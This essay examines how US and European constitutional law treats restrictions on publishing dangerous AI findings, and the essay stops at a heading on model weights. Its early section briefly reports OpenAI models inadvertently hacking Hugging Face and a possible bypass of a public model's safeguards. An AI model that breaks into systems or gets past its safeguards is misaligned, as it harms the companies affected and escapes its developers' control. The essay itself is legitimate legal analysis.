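# Constitutional protection of scientific freedom and limits on publishing dangerous AI research

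## Three kinds of AI finding and the rights that protect publishing them

Scientific freedom is the legal freedom to choose a research question, pursue it and publish the answer without state interference. Some constitutions name it, while under others, including that of the United States, it exists mainly as part of free speech. The freedom has limits everywhere, and many of the hardest cases involve dual-use research, which is legitimate research whose results could also help someone cause serious harm. Nuclear physics, cryptography and the study of dangerous viruses produced such cases before artificial intelligence did.

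Governments, funders and companies now sometimes want to keep a finding about an AI model unpublished because it could help a criminal or a hostile state. Whether a court would uphold the restriction depends on who imposed it, what it covers and which constitution applies. Courts have decided very little about AI research, so lawyers argue mostly from older cases about bombs, codes and state secrets.

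### Capability, jailbreak and alignment-failure findings

A capability finding shows that an AI model can do something dangerous, or how someone made it able to. For example, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used one of its Claude models to find a much better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. They also found a new way to attack a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher (one that uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt a message). Neither attack affected any system in use, and the company published both in July 2026.

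In December the same company withheld a capability finding. In a joint statement with its competitor OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two firms had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The firms restricted access to the findings and declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. The subject is much the same as in July, but this time the public depends on the cryptography.

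A jailbreak finding shows that someone can bypass a model's safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse certain requests. The finding may include the working method, or it may report only that a trick worked, say, nine times out of ten. This difference matters a good deal in law and in practice. In June 2026 the US government got involved over a possible bypass of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a public model, although the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that Anthropic described the problem as narrow.

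An alignment-failure finding shows that a model acted against the intentions of its developers or users. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) describes how the two companies tested each other's models for misalignment and posted the results. According to the article, the term commonly refers to a model not doing what its builders want. A more serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later reported that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

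Publishing each kind of finding puts different people at risk. A capability finding mainly endangers whoever relies on the thing under attack. A jailbreak finding published with its method gives a tool to anyone who can copy text into a chat window. An alignment-failure finding usually gives an attacker little and mostly embarrasses the developer, though raw logs can reveal unrepaired flaws or personal data. Embarrassment to a company is a much weaker reason for silence than danger to the public, so a government that wants to suppress an alignment-failure finding will have trouble identifying a harm that justifies it. The kinds can also overlap. If a model accidentally breaks into a real company, the incident is evidence of both its capability and its misbehavior.

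### Papers, code, weights and access

Publishing a paper is different from releasing what it describes. People can read both papers and code, but a computer can also run code. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Someone who has the weights and the architecture can run the model. Access means letting outsiders send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers.

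A researcher can prove that a full attack works by sending code that anyone can run to check that it recovers keys, according to a post on the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026). The attack on HAWK, for example, runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. The AES result, a subtler speed-up, is harder to check. A machine-checkable proof helps, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem states the right thing. Withholding code therefore deprives other scientists of their quickest way to catch a mistake. Releasing code that breaks only a weakened version of the target, as in the HAWK demonstration, could reduce this loss.

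The law may treat these releases differently as well. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider research papers, algorithms, weights, model outputs and access separately. They expect US courts to protect algorithms but probably not weights, because engineers discuss algorithms with one another but don't discuss trillions of parameters one by one. Both support restricting dangerous AI, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher works, describes the project as a starting point on its page for Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025). Still, it is sound to treat these releases separately, and officials do so too. When the US Commerce Department imposed an export licence requirement on Anthropic in June 2026, its letter named two models but did not mention their individual outputs, as an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog pointed out.

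### Three manuscripts

Three invented manuscripts, one for each kind of finding, give the legal tests something definite to work on.

Manuscript A presents the mathematics of an attack that an AI model found on a cipher, and explains how the researchers got the model to produce it. The most similar published work is Anthropic's HAWK paper, and the most similar unpublished work is the withheld findings of December 2026. The case for publishing Manuscript A therefore depends heavily on whether anybody still uses the cipher.

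Manuscript B describes a working method for bypassing the safeguards on several public models. A reader could use it the same day, at least until the developers fix their models.

Manuscript C describes a model that broke rules during a test and includes the logs, which record the model's actions step by step. The developer would prefer that nobody read the manuscript.

### Nine ways to stop a publication

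Any of the three could run into one of the following obstacles, or several at once.

- A court order. A judge forbids publication, usually because the government has asked. In 1979 a US district court stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb.
- A secrecy rule. A statute makes a whole category of information secret. Under the US Atomic Energy Act some nuclear research is secret from the moment of its creation, even if the scientist has never worked for the government. Lawyers speak of information that is "born secret".
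- A licence. The author needs official permission first. The June 2026 letter worked this way: S&P Global (2026) reported that Anthropic would need a licence before any foreign person could use the two models.
- A criminal penalty. The author can publish but then faces prosecution. US prosecutors bring few pure leak cases, and Mark and Scher give one practical reason, which is that a public trial may expose still more of the secret.
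- A lawsuit. A company or a private person sues for damages, or for an order to take the work down.
- A funding condition. A grant comes with a promise to withhold certain results, or to let the funder review them before anyone else sees them.
- A contract. Employees and outside testers often sign confidentiality terms. Courts can put force behind such terms: in *Boronyák v. Hungary* (2024), a case that the blog Strasbourg Observers analysed, Hungarian courts had fined a man for disclosing the terms of his contract with a private company.
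- An informal request. An official asks for silence or delay and points to no legal power. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the Trump administration asked AI companies to pause work that could help break encryption.
- The author's own choice. Nobody else need be involved.

The last of these has had the most famous success. In February 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard withheld a paper that might have helped Germany build an atomic bomb, and colleagues did the same with theirs. Probably the most important of the withheld papers showed that graphite would work very well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Mark and Scher quote a history of US classification whose author thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently with the American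 result. That is a guess, but a reasonable one. The cryptographic findings of 2026 look harder to contain, because two companies reached them separately, and a third could presumably do so too.

Court orders, secrecy rules and licences operate before publication, while criminal penalties and most lawsuits for damages come afterwards. Lawyers call a government order or licence rule that stops speech before publication a prior restraint. American courts distrust prior restraints more than later penalties, because a successful restraint keeps the public from reading the material and judging whether the government overreacted. A secrecy label does not always act as a prior restraint in practice. Mark and Scher observe that in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, classification alone did not stop *The New York Times* from publishing a study it had obtained, and the government had to go to court.

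### Four guarantees

The First Amendment to the US Constitution does not mention science, so researchers rely on it as speakers. It bars Congress from making any law "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press" (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*). It lists no exceptions, so judges have had to work out the limits case by case.

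Article 5(3) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, explicitly protects science: "Arts and sciences, research and teaching shall be free." In the English text on the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* page, paragraph 2 subjects the rights of opinion and press in paragraph 1 to "general laws", but paragraph 3 has no such clause. A German legislature therefore cannot limit research by ordinary statute alone and must find a justification in the constitution itself.

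Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights reads in part, "The arts and scientific research shall be free of constraint." The next sentence requires only that academic freedom "be respected", a difference that Eurac Research, a research centre, has noted. Research can still be restricted. The Charter's official explanations, reproduced in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 13*, allow the same limits on research as the European Convention allows on expression. The explanations are not legally binding, but they guide interpretation. The agency also collects national guarantees, and Poland's is unusually helpful to authors because it covers the dissemination of research results as well as the research.

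The fourth text, Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, binds the member states of the Council of Europe, a larger group than the EU. It covers the freedom "to receive and impart information and ideas without interference by public authority". Its second paragraph permits restrictions that are "prescribed by law" and "necessary in a democratic society" for a listed aim, such as national security, public safety or the prevention of crime. Companies as well as individuals can rely on Article 10, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), a summary of case law by the Court's staff. That would help if an AI developer had written manuscript A or C.

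### Fixed tests and weighing

US law applies a different test to each category of speech restriction. A prior restraint is presumptively unconstitutional. A law that targets the content of speech must survive strict scrutiny, which governments seldom manage. The government needs a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, one that restricts neither much more speech than the interest requires nor so little that it fails to serve that interest. A law that burdens speech without targeting its content faces intermediate scrutiny, an easier test. Mark and Scher describe it as requiring that the law be substantially related to an important interest and leave open other ways to communicate. A ban on printing jailbreak prompts would normally face strict scrutiny, because an official has to read the text to know whether the ban applies. A limit on bulk e-mail, regardless of content, would face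 intermediate scrutiny.

European courts judge nearly all restrictions by proportionality. They ask whether the restriction has a legitimate aim, whether the means are suitable and necessary, and whether the burden on the author is excessive. The European Court of Human Rights first checks that the measure has a basis in law, then its aim, then its necessity, and the last step decides most cases. To be "necessary", a measure must meet a pressing social need, a stricter standard than "useful" or "reasonable" but a looser one than "indispensable". The Court also considers whether a less restrictive measure would have achieved the same aim.

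For Manuscript B, a lawyer in the United States would first ask whether the authors face an injunction, a licence rule or a criminal charge, because the answer largely determines the test. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg would ask in all three cases whether attackers already have the bypass from another source, and whether a delay of some weeks, while the developers repair their models, would have been enough. It would treat the severity of an outright ban as one factor among several.

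American disputes tend to be about which category a restriction belongs in, while European disputes tend to be about how strong the reasons for it are. The two approaches overlap, though. American narrow tailoring involves some of the same reasoning as the European search for a less restrictive measure, and the European Court uses a kind of category when it gives states less latitude where press freedom is at stake.

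Under either system, the first question to ask is who imposes the restriction, because constitutional rights mostly bind the state. A company that withholds its own result has violated nobody's freedom of speech. If the state is responsible, the next question is whether the law protects the material. It almost certainly protects a paper, but perhaps not a file of weights. The third question is which test applies. That depends on the country and, in the United States, on the legal instrument used. The test determines how much harm the government has to prove and how good its evidence must be. The last question is whether the government followed proper procedure. A restriction that passes every other step can still fail here, so an author who got no reasons, no prompt decision and no access to a judge may win even though the danger was real.

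## Find out whether the state is behind the withholding

The First Amendment restrains only the government, so researchers whose company refuses to release a paper have no free-speech claim against it, though they may have a contract dispute. The company also has a free-speech right to keep quiet, so a court order to publish would create a constitutional problem.

The legal position changes if an official caused the decision to withhold. Lawyers call conduct attributable to government "state action". In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), a case about nursing homes, the Supreme Court held that the state is responsible for a private decision if it coerced the decision, or encouraged it so strongly that the law should treat the choice as the state's own. Merely approving of what a company does is not enough. Officials and AI companies talk regularly, so most disputes will be about how much pressure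 an official applied.

### When a request becomes a threat

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Court considered a Rhode Island commission that tried to keep certain books away from young people. The commission could not ban or seize books, but it sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police then visited to ask what they had done about the lists. One distributor stopped filling orders for the listed books and returned unsold copies. The Court treated this as unconstitutional censorship, although the distributor was technically free to ignore the notices. The case matters for researchers because the publishers brought it, which means that a speaker can sue over a threat made to someone else.

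The Court restated the rule in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator, which supervises insurers. The National Rifle Association alleged that in 2018 she privately offered the insurer Lloyd's leniency on violations of insurance law if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court unanimously held that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Officials may criticize a speaker and urge others to stop dealing with it, but they may not try to punish or suppress speech through conduct that a reasonable person would understand as a threat of government action.

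Lower courts decide how a reasonable person would understand a request by looking at the official's wording and tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the listener, whether the listener took the request as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. No single factor is decisive. A threat can be implicit, and an offer of leniency can have the same effect.

Many plaintiffs will never get that far, because of *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressed the platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. By six votes to three, the Court held that they lacked standing, which requires an injury that the defendant caused and that a court order could cure. The platforms had their own reasons for removing such posts and had begun before some of the contacts with officials, so the plaintiffs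 could not trace particular removals to particular officials. To get an injunction, they also had to show that an official was likely to cause a platform to restrict at least one of them in the near future. Some plaintiffs argued that they had lost the chance to hear other people, but the Court required a concrete connection between listener and speaker.

Damages are harder still to get. After the Supreme Court sent *Vullo* back, the appeals court gave Vullo immunity from damages. Federal officials have even more protection, because the Supreme Court refused in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) to allow damages suits against them for First Amendment retaliation. A researcher under pressure from a federal agency would realistically ask a judge to order the agency to stop.

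### The 2026 request to pause cryptography research

These rules became relevant to a dispute in autumn 2026, though most of its facts are secret. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarized a *New York Times* story of 3 December that relied on unnamed sources. According to that story, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to halt their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. At that point neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request.

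Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI issued their joint statement on the withheld findings, saying they had consulted the government closely "on what to disclose and when". They did not mention a request to pause. But they argued, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which reads like a polite objection to a pause.

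On 6 December VandeHei reported for the news site Axios that Google was also involved, to a lesser extent, and that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work. He also reported that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back" several, which could matter more in court. He compared this to a secret regulatory regime, although he approved of it.

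On 8 December, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked companies to pause research into encryption (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The accounts may conflict less than they appear to, because an official who asked for a smaller team and closer coordination might not think of that as slowing AI. But Faisal and VandeHei both paraphrase the request, so outsiders cannot judge its wording or tone.

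On the *Vullo* factors, the public evidence mostly suggests persuasion. Neither Faisal nor VandeHei reports that an official mentioned a penalty, and the NSA has no general power to license or punish AI companies. But other parts of the administration do have such powers. The Commerce Department had imposed an export licence requirement on Anthropic in June, and in February and March the Department of War had tried to cut the company off from government business. An executive could therefore reasonably take a polite request as a threat. If VandeHei is right that officials have held back models, the case for coercion is much stronger, because a company that needs informal approval for its next model will be reluctant to refuse a request.

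The companies' own conduct suggests that the state did not force them to withhold the research. They described close cooperation, and VandeHei wrote that all three welcomed the NSA's public warning and its guidance on replacing old encryption. They also had their own reason to keep attacks on the internet's cryptography private. Anthropic had published its attack on HAWK in July without apparent difficulty, and it had been willing to sue the government in March. On the facts now public, a court would probably not find coercion.

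### Who could sue over the request

The companies could most easily show an injury, but they would have to contradict their own account of a cooperative relationship. Employees who wanted to publish would have to prove that the company would have released the paper if the NSA had never asked, which is difficult when the company has said it wants the methods kept private.

Outside cryptographers would have a weaker case. *Murthy* rules out a suit by someone who merely wanted to read the paper. A cryptographer who lost a collaboration with one of the laboratories because of the request would have a better argument. Any plaintiff would need documents showing the request, the company's reply and preferably an earlier plan to publish. A plaintiff who objected to the pause itself would also have to persuade the court that the First Amendment protects doing the research as well as publishing it.

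The government would also have difficulties if a court reached the merits. On 2 December the NSA issued a notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, while the NSA and two other federal bodies said in a joint notice that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) sets the two side by side. The notices are compatible, since a serious threat need not be immediate, but a judge would want to know which description had justified the request.

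Commentators are wrong to call every request of this kind censorship, as they often do. Officials may know things that a company doesn't, and a company that can safely refuse has lost no legal right by agreeing. But a decision isn't necessarily free just because everyone involved calls it voluntary. The distributor in Rhode Island was legally free to ignore the commission, but not in practice.

### The voluntary review of 1981

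Cryptographers have been through something similar. In the 1970s academics began to publish serious work on codes, until then largely a government subject. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and withdrew it after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, warned publicly that publication could harm national security and raised the possibility of legislation. At the agency's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, then set up a study group that included members of the main professional societies.

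In 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary review. Authors would send their cryptography manuscripts to the NSA before publication, and the agency could ask them to change a paper or hold it back. If an author and the agency disagreed, a committee of five would give its opinion, with three members coming from a list drawn up by the National Academy of Sciences. Authors and journals could still publish whatever they liked. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought the government had not shown a danger that justified any such restraint.

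A compulsory law was a possibility during these talks, but proposing legislation is ordinary politics, and a court would be unlikely to treat it as a threat of the kind in *Vullo*. Individual authors had little to fear from refusing the NSA's requests, but refusing could be harder for a company that depended on government contracts. In 1989 Xerox, a large government contractor, submitted a paper by the cryptographer Ralph Merkle that described two new ciphers. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. A reviewer then passed a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and civil-liberties activist, who posted it on the internet.

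The 1981 scheme at least had a written procedure, an independent committee and a public report that opponents could criticize. Nobody has reported any equivalent for the 2026 request. AI researchers who receive such a request could reasonably ask for written reasons, an end date, an independent person to appeal to, and a written assurance that they won't be penalized for refusing. Whether or not they get that assurance, the reply would be useful evidence of whether the state is behind the withholding.

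### Punishment after the fact: Anthropic v. Department of War

Officials can also punish a speaker without first asking for silence. The closest American precedent involving an AI company comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on keeping its bans on using them for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly explained the refusal on 26 February 2026.

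The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and a few days later he formally designated the company a supply chain risk. Congress created that label in response to fears of sabotage and hidden malicious code.

Anthropic sued in California and won summary judgment on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied the usual three-part test for retaliation in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The plaintiff must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from continuing, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government must then show that it would have done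 the same thing without the speech, not just that it could have.

The government argued that this was only a contract negotiation. Lin disagreed, partly because in *Vullo* the Supreme Court had refused to treat pressure on business relationships as unrelated to speech. Amodei had been discussing how far government should use AI in war and surveillance, and Lin placed such speech at the heart of the First Amendment. The evidence of motive was unusually direct. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and the internal memorandum behind the designation included a complaint about its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

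The government also could not show that the restrictions alone would have led to the same result. They had been in place for two years, during which agencies praised Claude and gave Anthropic a high-level security clearance. The day after the designation, the official who had written the memorandum emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and it did not dispute that the company has no access to a model once the military is running it. Its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic not to tamper with future models. Judge Lin found no articulable basis for that fear beyond the company's questions, its contract terms and its public criticism. She did not think a supplier becomes a potential adversary by asking awkward questions or being stubborn about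 terms. She wrote that courts owe the government deference on national security but still have to decide for themselves what the First Amendment protects. At the hearing she had asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President, and its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

Under the ruling, the department may still choose another supplier and may lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. Lin applied the ordinary retaliation test because the government had gone far beyond any contract. When an agency merely ends or declines a contract, judges weigh the contractor's speech against the agency's interest in running its work, which is an easier test for the government to meet. Lin concluded that Anthropic would have won under that test too. She did not decide whether the government had also discriminated against the company's viewpoint.

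The case also concerned criticism of policy rather than an attempt to stop Anthropic from publishing research. But the criticism was closely related to research, because Amodei based his objections on how Claude behaves and where it fails. In a brief to the court, 38 people who work at AI companies warned that the punishment chilled professional debate about the risks of these systems. A developer blacklisted after publishing an alignment failure that embarrassed a government customer would have a good argument under this ruling, but probably much weaker evidence, because few officials state their motives on social media.

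The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, has since rejected Anthropic's petitions in a case with nearly the same facts. Hegseth had also relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and challenges under that act go straight to the D.C. Circuit. In the 25 September ruling, the majority held that the Secretary had not exceeded his authority under the act or the Constitution, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary in a litigation database.

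CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, explains the statutory reasoning in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority read the act's definition of a supply chain risk as covering what a company does, whatever its motive, so Anthropic's open insistence on its own terms could count. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the act as aimed at deliberate and deceptive sabotage.

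On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. In California, the government had already appealed an earlier, temporary order by Lin, and both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin's judgment is a strong argument for a researcher who suffers retaliation, but it is a trial court's ruling and binds no other judge. Anyone who relies on it should first check that it still stands.

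### Grants, government contracts and confidentiality agreements

The government can also restrict publication through the conditions it attaches to funding. No one has a right to a federal grant, and an agency may decide what its money pays for. But in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (*AID v. AOSI*, 2013), the Supreme Court held that the government may not use funding conditions to control speech outside the funded program. Congress had required groups that received money to fight HIV/AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court struck down the requirement because a group could not adopt that policy to get the grant and then contradict it on its own time and money.

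A trial court had already applied similar reasoning to research in *Stanford v. Sullivan* (1991). The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, offered Stanford University a contract to study an artificial heart device. One clause required Stanford to give notice before publishing preliminary findings and let the official in charge of the contract block publication. Stanford refused the clause and lost the contract to another university. Judge Harold Greene held that the clause was unconstitutional because it bound the researchers at all times, even outside the funded work, and its standards for blocking a paper were too vague. They allowed the agency to suppress findings that might have adverse effects on the agency itself.

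Suppose a federal agency pays a university group to look for ways around the safeguards of AI models. A duty to tell the affected developers 60 days before publishing a jailbreak finding would probably be lawful, since it concerns the funded project, expires on its own and gives nobody a veto. A clause that let a program officer block any result harmful to the agency's interests would look very much like Stanford's. A condition that barred the group from publishing jailbreak research funded by anyone else would conflict with *AID v. AOSI*. In a 2020 sequel to that case, the Court held that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a laboratory in Munich with an American grant could not rely on these cases.

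Researchers who accept access to government secrets give up much more. Frank Snepp, a former officer of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), had promised to submit anything he wrote about the agency for review before publication, but he published a book on the fall of Saigon without doing so. For the purposes of the case, the government conceded that the book contained nothing classified. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court still enforced the promise and awarded the government his profits. An AI researcher who signs a similar agreement, perhaps to test models for an intelligence agency, may have to submit papers on related subjects long after leaving, even if they contain no secrets. A contractor without access to secrets is usually bound only by the contract, whose terms can be challenged on the same grounds as those in Stanford's.

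Researchers keep their free-speech rights when they take public money, but the First Amendment won't necessarily free them from an agreement they have signed. Stanford refused the clause and then challenged it, while Snepp signed, broke his promise and lost his earnings. Refusing a clause is a much safer way to contest it than signing and then breaking it, though a researcher who refuses may lose the grant.

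Staff confidentiality agreements at private companies are ordinary contracts. A court that enforces one is part of the state, but the Supreme Court held in *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991) that the First Amendment does not prevent judges from enforcing confidentiality promises under general law. In that case, a newspaper had broken its promise to keep a source's name secret. An agreement that a government agency had demanded would be more open to challenge, but the employee would have to prove that the agency had pressured the company.

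Statutes give some employees a way around these agreements. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects certain safety staff at the largest AI developers if they report a catastrophic risk to the authorities or to someone in charge at the company. It does not give them a right to publish, so an employee who has written up a dangerous flaw may be able to send the draft to the state's attorney general but not to a journal.

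## Check whether the material counts as protected speech in the United States

A researcher who can show that the government is responsible for a restriction must next show that the First Amendment covers the material. If the material isn't covered, a court will normally uphold any rule that is a rational way to pursue a legitimate goal, and almost every safety rule passes that test. A single project may contain prose, prompts, code, model weights and transcripts, and a court can treat each differently.

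### Papers in prose

A scientific paper is speech even when its subject is dangerous, and the First Amendment protects it as strongly as it protects a political pamphlet. The protection covers equations, as well as technical information that the government fears. Even the judge who stopped *The Progressive* from printing its hydrogen bomb article treated the article as speech and asked whether the danger justified an exception. An author can still lose protection in narrow situations, for example by giving someone instructions to help them commit a crime.

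A prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards is usually prose too, but a machine acts on it. Judges have already faced this problem in cases about computer code, beginning with one about a student's cipher.

### Bernstein and the Snuffle cipher

In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he called Snuffle. US export rules classed encryption software as a munition but did not control one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short string that nobody can turn back into the input. Bernstein thought this distinction was absurd, and he designed Snuffle to show that a programmer could build a cipher around a publicly available hash function. His source code, the human-readable text of the program, filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything by itself.

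The Northern District of California's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996) describes the correspondence that followed. In June 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether export controls covered his paper and two programs. In August the department replied that Snuffle was a munition and he would need a licence to export it. He couldn't tell whether this included the paper, so in 1993 he asked about five items separately, and the department said all five were munitions. He sued in February 1995. Four months later the department wrote that its decisions had covered only the two programs.

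Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled for Bernstein three times. In April 1996 she held that source code is speech, because she saw no meaningful difference between a programming language and German or French. In December she held that the licence requirement was an unlawful prior restraint. The government had meanwhile moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which also required a licence, and Patel struck down that requirement in August 1997. The Commerce rules let anyone export a printed book containing encryption code, but not a floppy disk with the same code.

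In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld Patel's ruling by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code as mathematicians use equations, to state an idea precisely enough for others to test it. Bernstein had supported this with many statements from cryptographers and programmers, and the government had filed no evidence to rebut them.

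The government argued that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine directly. Fletcher rejected the idea that "one drop of 'direct functionality'" could cancel constitutional protection. She pointed out that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and said this should not allow the government to censor what people say. She struck down the licence rules because they gave officials unlimited discretion and applicants too few procedural safeguards.

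Her ruling was deliberately narrow. She wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and the panel gave no opinion on object code, the zeros and ones that a computer runs directly. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented because he thought source code was mainly a tool for building an encryption machine, which most people want to use rather than discuss. Judge Myron Bright, who joined Fletcher, acknowledged that Nelson had a valid point about the code's function.

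On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew Fletcher's opinion (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing could take place, and in April 2000 the appeals court sent the case back to Patel. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but the case ended in 2003 without a ruling in his favor. *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly* (McCullagh, 2003) reported that Patel dismissed the case after a government lawyer promised not to use the rules against cryptographers doing legitimate research. She told Bernstein he could return if there was a serious threat of enforcement.

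Only trial court rulings remain. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* calls the 1997 decision the leading case on encryption and the First Amendment, but that decision binds no other court. A lawyer can still use Fletcher's reasoning if the brief discloses that the court withdrew her opinion. Binding precedent would have to come from other appeals courts.

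### Code as text and code as tool

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing encryption code, but would need a licence for an electronic copy if it included controlled software. A trial judge ruled against Junger, reasoning that the code's function outweighed its expression.

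The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code. The judges compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. In their view, the code's function matters later, when a court weighs the government's reasons for regulating it. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government must show that the harm is real and that the rule will reduce it. The appeals court didn't decide whether the export rules would pass this test, and sent the case back because the government had just amended them. *Junger* binds federal trial courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

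In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Anthony Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit held that the government could require the sellers of a program called Recurrence to register as trading advisers. Customers did not need to understand the program. It told them when to buy and sell currency futures, and the sellers advertised that customers should obey it "with no second-guessing". The court reasoned that an instruction a person follows mechanically does not serve the purposes of free speech, but it accepted that the same signals might be speech to a customer who treated them as advice.

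A year later the same court decided *Universal City Studios v. Corley*. The hacker magazine *2600* had posted DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs, and film studios sued under a copyright law against distributing such tools. The judges went further than the *Bernstein* panel and held that even object code can be speech. They said a novel written in zeros and ones would deserve the same protection as one in English, even if few people could read it.

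The court nevertheless ruled against the magazine. Unlike a recipe, which a cook must understand and follow, a program can do its work worldwide after one click by somebody who understands none of it. The court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny and let the government regulate what the code did. According to FindLaw's *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), a content-neutral ban on posting such code does not violate the First Amendment.

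The court in *Corley* also explained how to reconcile these cases by considering whom a programmer is addressing. The First Amendment never protects communication with a computer, sometimes protects communication with a user, and does protect communication with another programmer. A researcher should therefore be able to show that the code was written for colleagues to read. Demonstration code attached to Manuscript A, the paper about an attack on a cipher, would meet that condition. A law against distributing tools that break ciphers in use might still apply to it, because such a law would target the code's effect.

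### Prompts

A jailbreak prompt in ordinary English is speech under any of these theories. Security researchers learn from its wording which weakness it exploits, and Fletcher's remark about spoken commands applies closely to it. A ban on printing it would normally face strict scrutiny.

The government's best answer comes from *Corley*. Someone can paste a prompt into a chat window and get its full effect without understanding a word, so a court might treat the prompt as a tool and apply intermediate scrutiny. This argument is stronger for less readable prompts. Some bypasses are strings of near-gibberish that a search program found by trial and error, which resemble object code more than prose, and a script that generates and submits bypasses automatically is code.

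### Training algorithms

Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms. They point out that engineers write, analyze and refine these algorithms in readable languages such as Python, and that universities teach similar techniques to graduate students. Much the same facts helped Bernstein.

They are less sure about a company's algorithms, because Bernstein worked in a university and a company's code is its property. This doubt seems overstated, because *Junger* depended on how programmers use source code, not on who employs them, and companies also have free-speech rights. The distinction between publishing an algorithm and running it is more useful. A limit on the computing power a developer may use for training would regulate conduct, even though the First Amendment protects the training code.

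### Model weights

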